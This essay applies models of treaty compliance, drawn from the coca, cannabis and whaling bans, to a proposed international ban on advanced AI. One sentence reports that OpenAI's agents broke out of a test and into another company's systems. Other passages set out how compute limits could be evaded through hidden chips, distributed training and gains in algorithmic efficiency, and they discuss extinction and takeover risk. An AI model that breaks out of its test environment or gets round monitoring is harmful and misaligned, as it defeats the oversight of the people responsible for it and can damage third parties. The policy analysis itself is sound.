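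Bolivia obtained its exception for the poorer of these two trades. The coca growers were an organized movement with leverage over the state long before their leader, Evo Morales, became president. In 2004, after years of protests and road blockades, the government agreed to let each family in the Chapare grow a small plot of coca. Morales won the presidency the following year with about 54% of the vote. No series of polls shows how Bolivian opinion on coca changed over time. The 61% vote for the 2009 constitution is weak evidence of that opinion, because the constitution also dealt with land, indigenous rights and much else.

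Traffickers had far more money than the growers but couldn't use it to campaign openly. They can bribe police and politicians, and often do, but they cannot hold a press conference at the UN or fund a lawful party. Many also have little reason to want legalization. Cocaine is expensive largely because it is illegal, so legalization would bring competitors and lower prices. Large illegal profits therefore motivate smuggling and corruption, which reduce compliance with a ban, but they don't necessarily motivate traffickers to seek a change in the law.

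### The cases compared

The table brings the cases together. Its entries for depth of erosion are rough judgements of how far the ban eroded in each place, or worldwide in the last row.

| Case | Money at stake | Opinion before the change | Route taken | Depth of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis, US states | Large illegal market; legal industry came later | Rising, about half in favour nationally | Open breach, usually by popular vote | Deep |
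| Cannabis, Canada | Large, mostly illegal | Majority in favour | Open breach by parliament | Deep |
| Cannabis, Uruguay | Small | Majority reportedly against | Open breach by parliament | Deep |
| Whaling, Japan | Small and subsidized | Mild approval, little demand | Withdrawal | Deep legally, but fewer whales killed |
| Coca leaf, Bolivia | Modest | Probably favourable | Withdrawal and re-accession with a reservation | Narrow |
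| Cocaine, worldwide | Tens of billions of dollars | Little support for legalization | None | Poor compliance, ban intact |

The amount of money in a trade does not predict whether its ban erodes. Cocaine is the richest trade in the table and the only one for which no government has claimed an exception, while Japan left the whaling convention entirely even though its whaling was subsidized. Public opinion is a somewhat better predictor, since legalizing cocaine has little public support and the largest breaches, in North America, followed a long rise in support for legalizing cannabis. But it does not predict what happened in Uruguay and explains little in Japan.

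In all five cases of legal change, a group wanted the change and could pursue it through lawful politics: ballot campaigners in Colorado, governing parties in Canada and Uruguay, growers in Bolivia, and officials and local politicians in Japan. Cocaine producers have no comparable group. This explains the cases more convincingly than profit alone, but it is also easier to fit to any case afterwards, because a government that changes a law always includes someone who wanted to change it.

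Six cases cannot establish any of these explanations. A factor with only two values, such as "popular" or "unpopular", would match the outcome in all six cases by luck about once in 64 tries, even if it had nothing to do with whether a ban erodes. Someone who tested 20 such factors would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The cases are also not independent, since Canada's government could watch what happened in neighbouring American states. In addition, five of the six were included because a ban had weakened.

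The American states allow a somewhat fairer test because the comparison includes states that have not legalized recreational cannabis. Of the 22 states where citizens can readily put a law to a vote, 13 have legalized it, compared with 11 of the other 28. We would expect a difference in this direction if that ability mattered, but with so few states it could easily be chance. The timing is more suggestive, because the first eight states to legalize all did so by citizens' initiative, and no legislature legalized it until 2018.

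## Models of when a state keeps to a ban

A government also considers what it would lose by breaking a ban, which is partly why money and public opinion did not fully explain those cases. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to compare that loss with what the government would gain.

### The compliance condition

There is no world police force to make states obey treaties. A UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) study of environmental agreements concludes that treaties must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to comply.

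Suppose that a state would gain G, once, by breaking a ban. Other states would then retaliate or stop cooperating, which would cost it L every year from the following year. Governments usually care less about later years, so let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives next year compared with this one. Next year's loss then counts as dL, the following year's as d²L, and so on. These losses add up to dL/(1 − d), so the state keeps to the ban as long as:

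G ≤ dL/(1 − d)

Rosendorff and Milner (2001) prove a version of this condition for trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Their L is how much more a state gets each year when everyone cooperates than when nobody does.

If d is 0.9, the limit on G is 9L. A gain that starts at L and doubles every year reaches 8L after three years and passes the limit about two months later. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

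| Assumption | Limit on G | Years until a doubling gain passes it |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9 | 9L | 3.2 |
| d = 0.95 (a more patient government) | 19L | 4.2 |
| d = 0.9, with the yearly loss doubled | 18L | 4.2 |
| d = 0.9, with a one-in-three chance of getting caught | 3L | 1.6 |
| d = 0.9, with a 20% chance each year that the ban collapses anyway | 2.6L | 1.4 |

If a state's gain from breaking a ban doubles every year, doubling the penalty delays a violation by only one year. A fixed penalty can therefore only delay a violation if the gain keeps growing, though it could prevent one indefinitely if the gain stayed the same.

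States that foresee this may break the ban sooner. Suppose everyone knows that the ban will collapse in its fourth year. In the third year there is no future cooperation left to lose, so every state breaks the ban then. They expect this, so they break it in the second year, and by the same reasoning in the first. Real governments can't predict the year of a collapse, but even a 20% yearly chance of collapse cuts the limit from 9L to 2.6L.

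The condition compares breaking a ban now with never breaking it. A state that trusted every rival to keep to the ban would do better to wait, since the gain would be larger next year. A state that fears a rival will move first loses that reason to wait.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by breaking the ban whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone kept it. In an assurance game, each state prefers to keep the ban if the others keep it, and breaks it only because it expects them to break it.

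The same ban can produce either game, depending on how much harm governments expect from the banned activity. The table shows invented payoffs for one state facing a single rival. The last column subtracts two points for harm that both states would suffer if either broke the ban.

| Outcome | Payoff with no shared harm | Payoff with a shared harm of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the ban | 3 | 3 |
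| The state breaks it and the rival keeps it | 4 | 2 |
| Both break the ban | 2 | 0 |
| The state keeps it and the rival breaks it | 1 | −1 |

Without the shared harm, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that breaks the ban gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival keeps it, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival breaks it. With the shared harm, a state that breaks the ban while its rival keeps it gets only 2 instead of 3, so this becomes an assurance game. If the rival breaks the ban, a state still does better by breaking it too, because the harm will happen anyway.

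In this example, the state should keep the ban if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to keep it too. If the shared harm were 10 points, a one-in-ten chance that the rival keeps the ban would be enough, so governments that fear an activity more need less trust in each other. But this holds only if all of them fear it. A government that expects no harm will break the ban, and a rival that knows this will break it too, however much it fears the result. Evidence that persuades every government of a danger may therefore do more to sustain a ban than heavier penalties. Which game describes superintelligence also depends on these beliefs.

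Neither game fits cannabis very well. Canada's benefit from legal shops hardly depends on whether other countries have them.

### How many states a treaty can hold

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many states would stay in a treaty that no outside power enforces. He concluded that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

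The FAO study works through an example with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country pays for its own clean-up, but all ten benefit. Treaty members choose the amount of clean-up that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

| Number of members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
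|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

When the treaty has two members, a third country earns 4,600 whether it joins or not, and the model assumes it joins. A fourth country would earn 5,600 inside the treaty but 6,200 outside, so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members and achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would gain.

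The members punish a country that leaves by cleaning up less themselves, which is then their best choice. In a large group, however, one departure changes so little that the punishment is too weak to deter anyone. Threatening to end cooperation forever would deter more strongly, but FAO points out that the threat isn't believable, since every country would gain by renegotiating after a breach. The compliance condition has the same problem, because it assumes that the yearly loss never ends. If the other states forgave a breach after two years, the limit at d = 0.9 would fall from 9L to 1.7L.

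The figure of three members depends on the assumptions about costs and benefits. Other versions of the model allow treaties with anywhere from no members to every country, but the large ones survive only where cooperation adds little. In a simulation of rich countries paying to conserve biological diversity, up to 71 countries could sustain full cooperation when cooperation was worth 0.02 units to a group of 20, but only three could when it was worth 1,823 units.

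Treaties with many members therefore seldom demand much more than governments would do anyway. The drug treaty partly fits this pattern. Most of its 186 parties would presumably ban heroin without it, and Canada stopped following the cannabis rule once its own policy changed. The result is more encouraging for a ban that only two or three states could break, because each would notice and respond if another broke it.

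### Escape clauses and the coca leaf

An escape clause might help a treaty survive when the gain from breaking it rises suddenly and then falls again. Rosendorff and Milner model two identical countries whose governments face pressure from domestic firms that varies randomly from year to year. A government can keep the agreement, break it for good, or suspend its promise for a year and accept an agreed penalty.

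Suppose again that d is 0.9, and that a shock makes one year's violation worth 12L. Without an escape clause, the government breaks the agreement because 12L exceeds the limit of 9L, and cooperation ends. If it can use an escape clause that reduces its gain by 3L, its net gain is roughly 9L instead of 3L, and cooperation resumes the next year. The other country tolerates this because it may later need the clause itself.

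If the penalty for using an escape clause is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. They break the agreement as though the clause did not exist if the penalty is too large. Rosendorff and Milner also think that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments bargain less fiercely over terms they can later suspend.

The evidence comes mostly from trade. Governments used the main escape clause in the postwar trade rules only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and it let injured exporters demand compensation or retaliate. They used the rules against "dumping" (exporting goods at unfairly low prices) more than 2,000 times from 1970 on, because those rules offered protection at a lower cost.

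Bolivia's reservation on the coca leaf worked somewhat like such a safety valve, since Bolivia faced consequences for it and stayed bound by the rest of the drug treaty. But unlike a trade escape clause, the reservation gave Bolivia a permanent exception, and Bolivia faced those consequences only once.

Countries that legalized cannabis found it easier to ignore the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) than to use a legal way out of their treaty obligations. A legal way out helps preserve a ban only if breaching the ban openly would be worse for the state.

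Escape clauses also suit arms treaties less well than trade agreements. Rosendorff and Milner observe that several Cold War arms treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, let a party withdraw but not suspend its obligations. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms than over trade. Another likely reason is that a government can easily reverse a year of higher tariffs, but would still have the missiles it built during a year's suspension of an arms treaty.

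### Reservations and the right to leave

The law professor Laurence Helfer makes a similar argument for withdrawal clauses in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). A right to leave attracts more members and lets negotiators include stricter obligations than states would accept if they could never leave. Reservations also widen membership, because a state can protect one domestic law and accept the rest of the treaty.

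*Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, studied international organizations created between 1945 and 2014. It found some statistical support for the idea that weak states join when they have a free right to leave, which insures them against later decisions by stronger members. This insurance is most valuable where the organization can decide without everyone's agreement.

Refusing a reservation can also lead a state to leave a treaty. In 2000 Trinidad and Tobago left a UN protocol on human rights complaints after the committee in charge rejected its reservation on death-penalty cases. Helfer also mentions Caribbean states that left a human rights treaty and tried to rejoin with a death-penalty reservation, as Bolivia later did for coca.

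The counter-argument is that easy exit also encourages opportunistic withdrawal. This can weaken a treaty before anyone leaves, because a government that expects its partners to quit has less reason to invest in complying. Reservations can also weaken a treaty if so many states claim exceptions that few are still bound by the same rules.

Helfer thinks the danger of an exit clause depends on whether a state that leaves also loses the treaty's benefits. Even a generous exit clause is fairly safe in a trade agreement, because a country that quits loses its partners' low tariffs, but a country that quits a climate treaty still benefits from everyone else's emissions cuts. When few states are involved, negotiators can require all of them to join and give none a right to leave. A 2003 convention on pollution in the Caspian Sea could enter into force only after all five coastal states had ratified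 it, and its drafters removed the withdrawal clause.

Counts of past withdrawals show that one state's exit from a treaty seldom sets off others. Schmidt argues that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty but makes other treaties harder to reform. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, Arias considers a cascade of exits unlikely after an American withdrawal, because public support for international agreements remains largely intact in other countries.

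Most of this evidence, however, comes from treaties that one member can leave without endangering the others. A treaty is more likely to unravel in an assurance game, where each state's restraint depends on trusting the others.

### Sanctions on whaling and the missing punisher for cannabis

American pressure on Japan in the 1980s is a useful test of the compliance condition because the threatened loss, Japan's fishing quota in American waters, was easy to identify. The condition predicts that Japan would stop commercial whaling while the quota was worth more than the whaling, then resume once the United States had nothing left to take away.

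The first prediction was roughly right, although Japan continued to hunt under research permits. The second was wrong, because Japan did not resume commercial whaling until 2019, even though it had lost its fishing quota by 1988 and could have left the convention at any time. Either leaving had other drawbacks, or research whaling already gave Japanese officials most of what they wanted.

A penalty also deters only if the state expects someone to impose it. Norway, for example, escaped American sanctions when it resumed commercial whaling. Sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them too, which makes the threat less believable.

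Nobody was willing to punish countries for breaching the ban on cannabis. The INCB only criticized them, and the United States had legal markets of its own. If L is close to zero, so is the limit on G, and any government that sees a benefit in legalization can be expected to legalize, as Canada and Uruguay did.

By that reasoning, though, many more countries would have legalized cannabis. Most governments probably see no benefit in legalizing because they or their voters still disapprove of the drug, so domestic opinion restrains them more than the treaty does. A ban can therefore outlast its main enforcer. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021) observes that some institutions decay and others prove resilient when their leading state withdraws altogether.

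### What the models leave out

These models treat each country as a single decision-maker with clear aims. Rosendorff and Milner include domestic politics, but only as random pressure that varies from year to year. American support for legal cannabis instead grew over several decades, and a clause that offers temporary relief is little help when voters have changed their minds permanently.

The gains and losses also fall on different people within a country. Whaling needed subsidies, so G was probably negative for Japan as a whole, and a model that treated the country as one actor would have predicted no whaling.

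National identity is even harder to include. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that threats of sanctions helped turn whaling into a matter of principle. If so, the threats also increased the value of defiance, and a heavier penalty might not have improved compliance. A modeller could add national pride to G, but nobody can measure pride in advance, so the condition could then explain any outcome after the fact.

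People also don't always choose the option that pays them most. Helfer describes an experiment in which researchers offered players of a prisoner's dilemma a fixed payment to leave the game. The cooperative players were earning less, so the researchers expected them to leave more often, but more of the uncooperative players left. The researchers concluded that the cooperators felt some obligation to the group.

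Emotion may sway governments less than it sways volunteers in a laboratory, but governments don't seem to be perfectly calculating either. Galbraith (2013) finds in *Treaty Options* that the way a treaty frames the choice to make a reservation strongly affects what states do. A government that cared only about gains and losses would ignore the framing.

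## Trends that would press on a ban on advanced AI

No international ban on advanced AI exists, so nobody can observe one eroding. The compliance models suggest that such a ban would weaken if the gain from breaking it kept growing. Better methods could also let a developer reach a forbidden capability without exceeding the legal limit, a problem that the bans on whaling and cannabis do not have.

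### A limit on computation

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the fullest draft of a ban. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and consider a halt the only acceptable response to the risk of extinction. Their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train an AI model. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces these rules. People could go on using existing AI systems. The 10²⁴ limit is strict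 even by 2025 standards, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that much computation.

### Money and dependence

The leading AI companies earn far more than the legal industries in the earlier cases. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. That is about 30 times Colorado's legal cannabis sales in their best year. In September Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

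Large sums of money at stake did not predict erosion in the earlier cases, but AI companies, unlike cocaine traffickers, can campaign openly against a ban. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the draft agreement, expects them to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. He argues that people who run AI companies tend to believe in advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it. He also cites an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked the company's critics.

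These companies could stay in business under a compute threshold by selling access to their existing models. They would therefore have something to lose by breaking the rules, but also the income to campaign for a higher limit. Investors would have reason to join that campaign. Barnett points out that spending on data centres is based on the expectation that AI will keep improving, so a cap would hurt those investments even if every existing system kept running.

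He also expects the economy, the armed forces and ordinary people to become dependent on AI, which would make restraint harder. Use is growing. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 48% of registered American voters said in December 2025 that they used AI at least monthly, up six points from June. But the draft lets people keep existing systems, which weakens the threat that dependence on them poses to this kind of ban. Voters would be giving up future improvements, which are easier to forgo than a tool they use every day.

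Governments may find those improvements harder to forgo. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives about even odds that AI will automate most work this century and make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If one country grew at 30% a year and an equally large rival at 3%, the first economy would be twice the size of the second within three years, a prospect few governments in the rival's position would accept calmly. But Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their forecast extends economic models well beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

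### Public opinion

Recent polls in Western countries show widespread support for slowing AI down. How much support depends heavily on the question.

Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in the United States. The research firm Public First asked people in six countries to choose between pausing and continuing. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results from that survey, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* gives figures for Britain and Germany. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a separate British poll. The table paraphrases the questions.

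| Where and when | Choice offered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly | Fox News |
| US, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly | Labow |
| US, September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | The Blaze |
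| UK, September 2026 | The same | 51% pause | Digi24 |
| Germany, September 2026 | The same | 45% pause | Digi24 |
| UK, September 2026 | What should happen to the most powerful systems | 37% pause until safeguards are stronger, 18% stop altogether | LBC |

In polls, almost everyone prefers developing AI carefully to rushing it, but only about half choose a pause when the question mentions the benefits they would give up. Fewer than one in five Britons want development to stop permanently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

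Superintelligence may be easier to oppose than AI in general. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building it. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports higher support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause on AI with a ban on superintelligence. Because the bill does both, the 68% does not show how many voters want the ban alone.

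A ban's survival depends more on what people would accept if other countries went ahead. Public First found majorities in several of the six countries willing to fall behind if that meant developing AI more responsibly. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half of Americans considered competing with China a highly important aim for AI policy, while about eight in ten said this of keeping AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). These answers are encouraging, but respondents didn't have to give anything up. People might answer differently if they believed that a rival was months away from a decisive weapon.

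The September figures were probably higher because Public First interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, just after an Anthropic engineer had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. But concern was already growing. In the Fox News poll nine months earlier, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Opinion on AI is therefore moving towards restraint, whereas opinion on cannabis moved away from it for most of the period before legalization.

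Two features of the polls suggest that the trend could reverse. First, Americans are already divided by party, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying that AI is developing too fast. Second, they rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. If the personal benefits keep growing and no disaster occurs, people's favorable view of AI in their own lives may come to outweigh their concern about society.

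All these polls come from North America and western Europe. The draft agreement depends at least as much on China, where the government does not face competitive elections and public opinion would restrain it less directly.

### Losing ground while every state complies

Even a ban that every state obeyed could fail. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same AI capability with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation would allow more capable AI each year. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year.

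If a capability needs K times the permitted computation today, and better methods divide that requirement by r every year, it will fall within the limit after ln K / ln r years. The table uses both ends of Barnett's range and a value of 6 in between.

| Computation needed today | 3x a year | 6x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times the limit | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
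| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

An AI that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would become legal in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates and in 13 months at the fastest, even if no country withdrew from the ban, made a reservation or breached it. Erdil and Besiroglu cite older studies of image recognition that found slower progress, with efficiency doubling every 9 or every 16 months. At those rates, closing the same 100-fold gap would take about five or nine years.

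The coalition could respond by lowering the limit, which the draft allows. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, within 4.2 years the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, a level at which the draft originally lets anyone train without permission. The coalition would also have to tighten the rule on unmonitored chips. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 could do at the start, so inspectors would have to look for individual chips costing about $30,000 each.

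The chip rule already leaves little margin. By Erdil and Besiroglu's somewhat generous figures for the speed of an H100, 16 hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 months. A cheat could therefore reach the prohibited level without owning more chips than the draft allows outside monitored facilities.

Each reduction would also require a new political decision, which companies could lobby against. The whaling commission, which needed a three-quarters vote, stayed deadlocked for decades. Scher and colleagues try to avoid such deadlock by giving control to a small council, at first only the United States and China. Two members can decide quickly, but either could presumably block a change.

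### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting ban must also restrict research into more efficient methods. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months.

If research controls slowed progress from 3x to 1.5x a year, the 100-fold gap would last 11.4 years instead of 4.2. At 1.1x it would last 48 years. These slower rates are illustrations, since no government has tried to suppress this kind of research. The historical rates may overstate how fast progress would be under a ban, because they come from years when companies could test new ideas in ever larger training runs.

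Progress is uneven, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. With progress otherwise at 3x a year, another discovery of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4, with little warning. A wholly different approach to AI might need too little computation for the limit to matter.

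Enforcement would rely more on monitoring people than on monitoring machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable systems. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for leading researchers disappearing into a secret programme. Inspectors could also check that approved training runs used no unfamiliar methods.

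An earlier attempt to restrict technology gives some reason to doubt that a ban on advanced AI would hold. From the 1780s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, in order to keep its industrial methods at home. Erdil and Besiroglu report that people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and that England repealed the bans in the 1840s. England wanted to keep useful knowledge inside the country while its own factories continued to use it. A worldwide research ban would have to stop anyone from discovering the knowledge at all. That is harder in some ways, but easier in that researchers would have no legal industry in which to practise the forbidden skills.

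Controls on human researchers would matter much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett therefore counts AI that can automate AI research as dangerous even if it could do no direct harm. If a company built such a system before a ban began, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones.

### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Algorithmic progress is one of 15 ways Barnett thinks governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He judges how reversible each would be.

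| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that act autonomously | | |
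| Politics | | Dependence and public support; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Distributed training splits one large run among many small groups of chips, each of which might be legal. Inference scaling gives a trained model more computing time on a problem, which can improve its answers without further training.

Barnett considers five pathways almost impossible to reverse, all of them technical. He rates every political pathway as either difficult or possible to reverse. The bans on coca, cannabis and whaling weakened mainly through politics, so they offer little evidence about the pathways whose damage to an AI ban would be hardest to reverse.

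The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. Barnett calls company influence reversible, but the lopsided defeat of cannabis repeal in Massachusetts suggests that voters can grow attached to a legal industry. The loss of a chip monitoring system might be hard to repair if it had already destroyed trust between the United States and China. The pathways also interact. For example, hidden chips would make each improvement in algorithms more dangerous, because cheats would have more hardware to run it on.

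### Broken pledges and voluntary pauses

The closest thing so far to the erosion of an AI ban is a company's retreat from its own promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace.

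Anthropic's pledge was much weaker than a treaty, since the company could rewrite it without anyone's consent and no rival had promised anything in return. But a state that doubted its rivals' restraint could use the argument for dropping the pledge to justify leaving a ban.

Later in the year, however, events favored restraint. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. AP reported in September that OpenAI had paused training its latest models. That month the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for the industry to pace AI development. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed the call, according to Digi24.

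Anthropic's two positions are consistent, because a company that thinks restraint by one developer is useless has good reason both to abandon a promise to stop alone and to ask everyone to slow down together. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop training when it is alarmed by its own systems, but they are poor evidence that it would hold off for years while competitors continued.

Governments have not moved as far. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump resists a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in September he announced that several technology leaders had signed a document agreeing to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence and commit the government to seeking an international agreement.

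### Whether any state would gain by defecting

Some advocates think a ban on superintelligence would be unusually stable because nobody could profit from breaking it. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues that superintelligence would threaten every country no matter where it was built (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control.

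Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. The book's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* makes the most detailed case that a government that understood this danger would want to join a ban and help to enforce it. It compares building superintelligence to starting a nuclear war. North Korea defied international law to get nuclear weapons, but it has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die.

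The conclusion follows if every capable government accepts the premise. But a government could instead compare building superintelligence to acquiring a nuclear weapon, which North Korea has done. Leaders who thought they could control the system would expect to gain its power without causing the disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some state might be reckless enough to build superintelligence even if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Whether a government would do so depends on how it weighs the two outcomes. If it values success at B and counts extinction as a loss of C, building has a positive expected value whenever the chance of extinction is below B/(B + C). This threshold is about 9% for a government that considers extinction ten times as bad as success is good, so it would build at a 5% risk. The threshold falls to about 1% for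 a government that considers extinction a hundred times as bad, so it would refuse. Either government would accept a higher risk if it expected a rival to build superintelligence anyway, because its own restraint would then save fewer lives.

Experts' estimates of the danger fall on both sides of such limits. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilizational catastrophe at 10% to 25%. But in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, only 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If specialists disagree this much, governments with different advice and ambitions will probably disagree too.

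If several governments could build superintelligence, a ban would depend most on the one least worried about the risk. If there were ten such governments, and each had an independent 10% chance of deciding that the risk was worth taking, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them did. With only two, the chance would be 19%.

Browne's own example supports the same worry. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that AI researchers have no such calculation. But a government under military pressure might accept a much weaker one, particularly from scientists who wanted to proceed.

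These advocates would all rely on enforcement as well as shared fear. Miotti wants credible deterrence and control over the supply of chips, and Yudkowsky and Soares would use military force against a state that refused to stop. In the compliance models, they would be adding a heavy penalty to deter any government that doubted the danger. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could block AI's economic effects for decades. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been useful but has not stopped proliferation. Their view seems more realistic than the claim that no state would see a gain in breaking a ban, although a visible disaster could bring governments' beliefs much closer together.

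### Compared with whales and cannabis

An AI ban would have some advantages over the earlier ones. People can grow cannabis in a cupboard with a lamp, but training the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. A few factories make nearly all of those chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and manufacturing equipment. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. In this respect AI is closer to Antarctic whaling, which required factory ships that other countries could see and count.

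Few countries could break the ban at first. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between these two governments could therefore address most of the immediate danger, whereas the drug treaty has to be enforced in 186 countries.

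Both advantages are shrinking. Barnett reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly through both smuggling and legal sales, and that companies continue to publish research on distributed training. If algorithms improved until a home computer could train a dangerous model, police would face much the same task as they do with home-grown cannabis. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

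A breach of a ban on advanced AI would also be harder to undo. Most whale stocks could absorb Japan's research catch, and Thailand could partly reverse its legalization of cannabis. Training a dangerous AI model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards, and the files of the largest freely available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett points out that developers routinely make many copies during training, and that nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Even a state that broke the ban once and then invited inspectors in could not fully restore its rivals' confidence.

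## Exit clauses in draft agreements to limit AI

A breach of an AI ban would be so hard to undo that drafters have more reason to make withdrawal difficult than those who wrote the drug and whaling treaties had. The two most detailed proposals on withdrawal take nearly opposite approaches. Scher and colleagues would let a country leave only after it had given up most of its AI hardware, while Finke would let it leave on four months' notice.

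### Leaving under Article XV

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has no end date. Article XV lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and no other member can overrule that decision. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have similar clauses, but this draft requires 12 months' notice instead of three.

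During those 12 months, the departing state must help the other members confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It has to give up its equipment for making advanced chips and every "covered chip cluster", meaning any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. It can destroy this hardware or send it abroad, under arrangements that the Executive Council approves. The Council's initial members are the United States and China.

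A state that withdraws can still become a target of force. Article XII lets any member take "protective actions" against a state or company if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members should normally try sanctions and other measures first. They also promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, but a state that has withdrawn is no longer bound by that promise.

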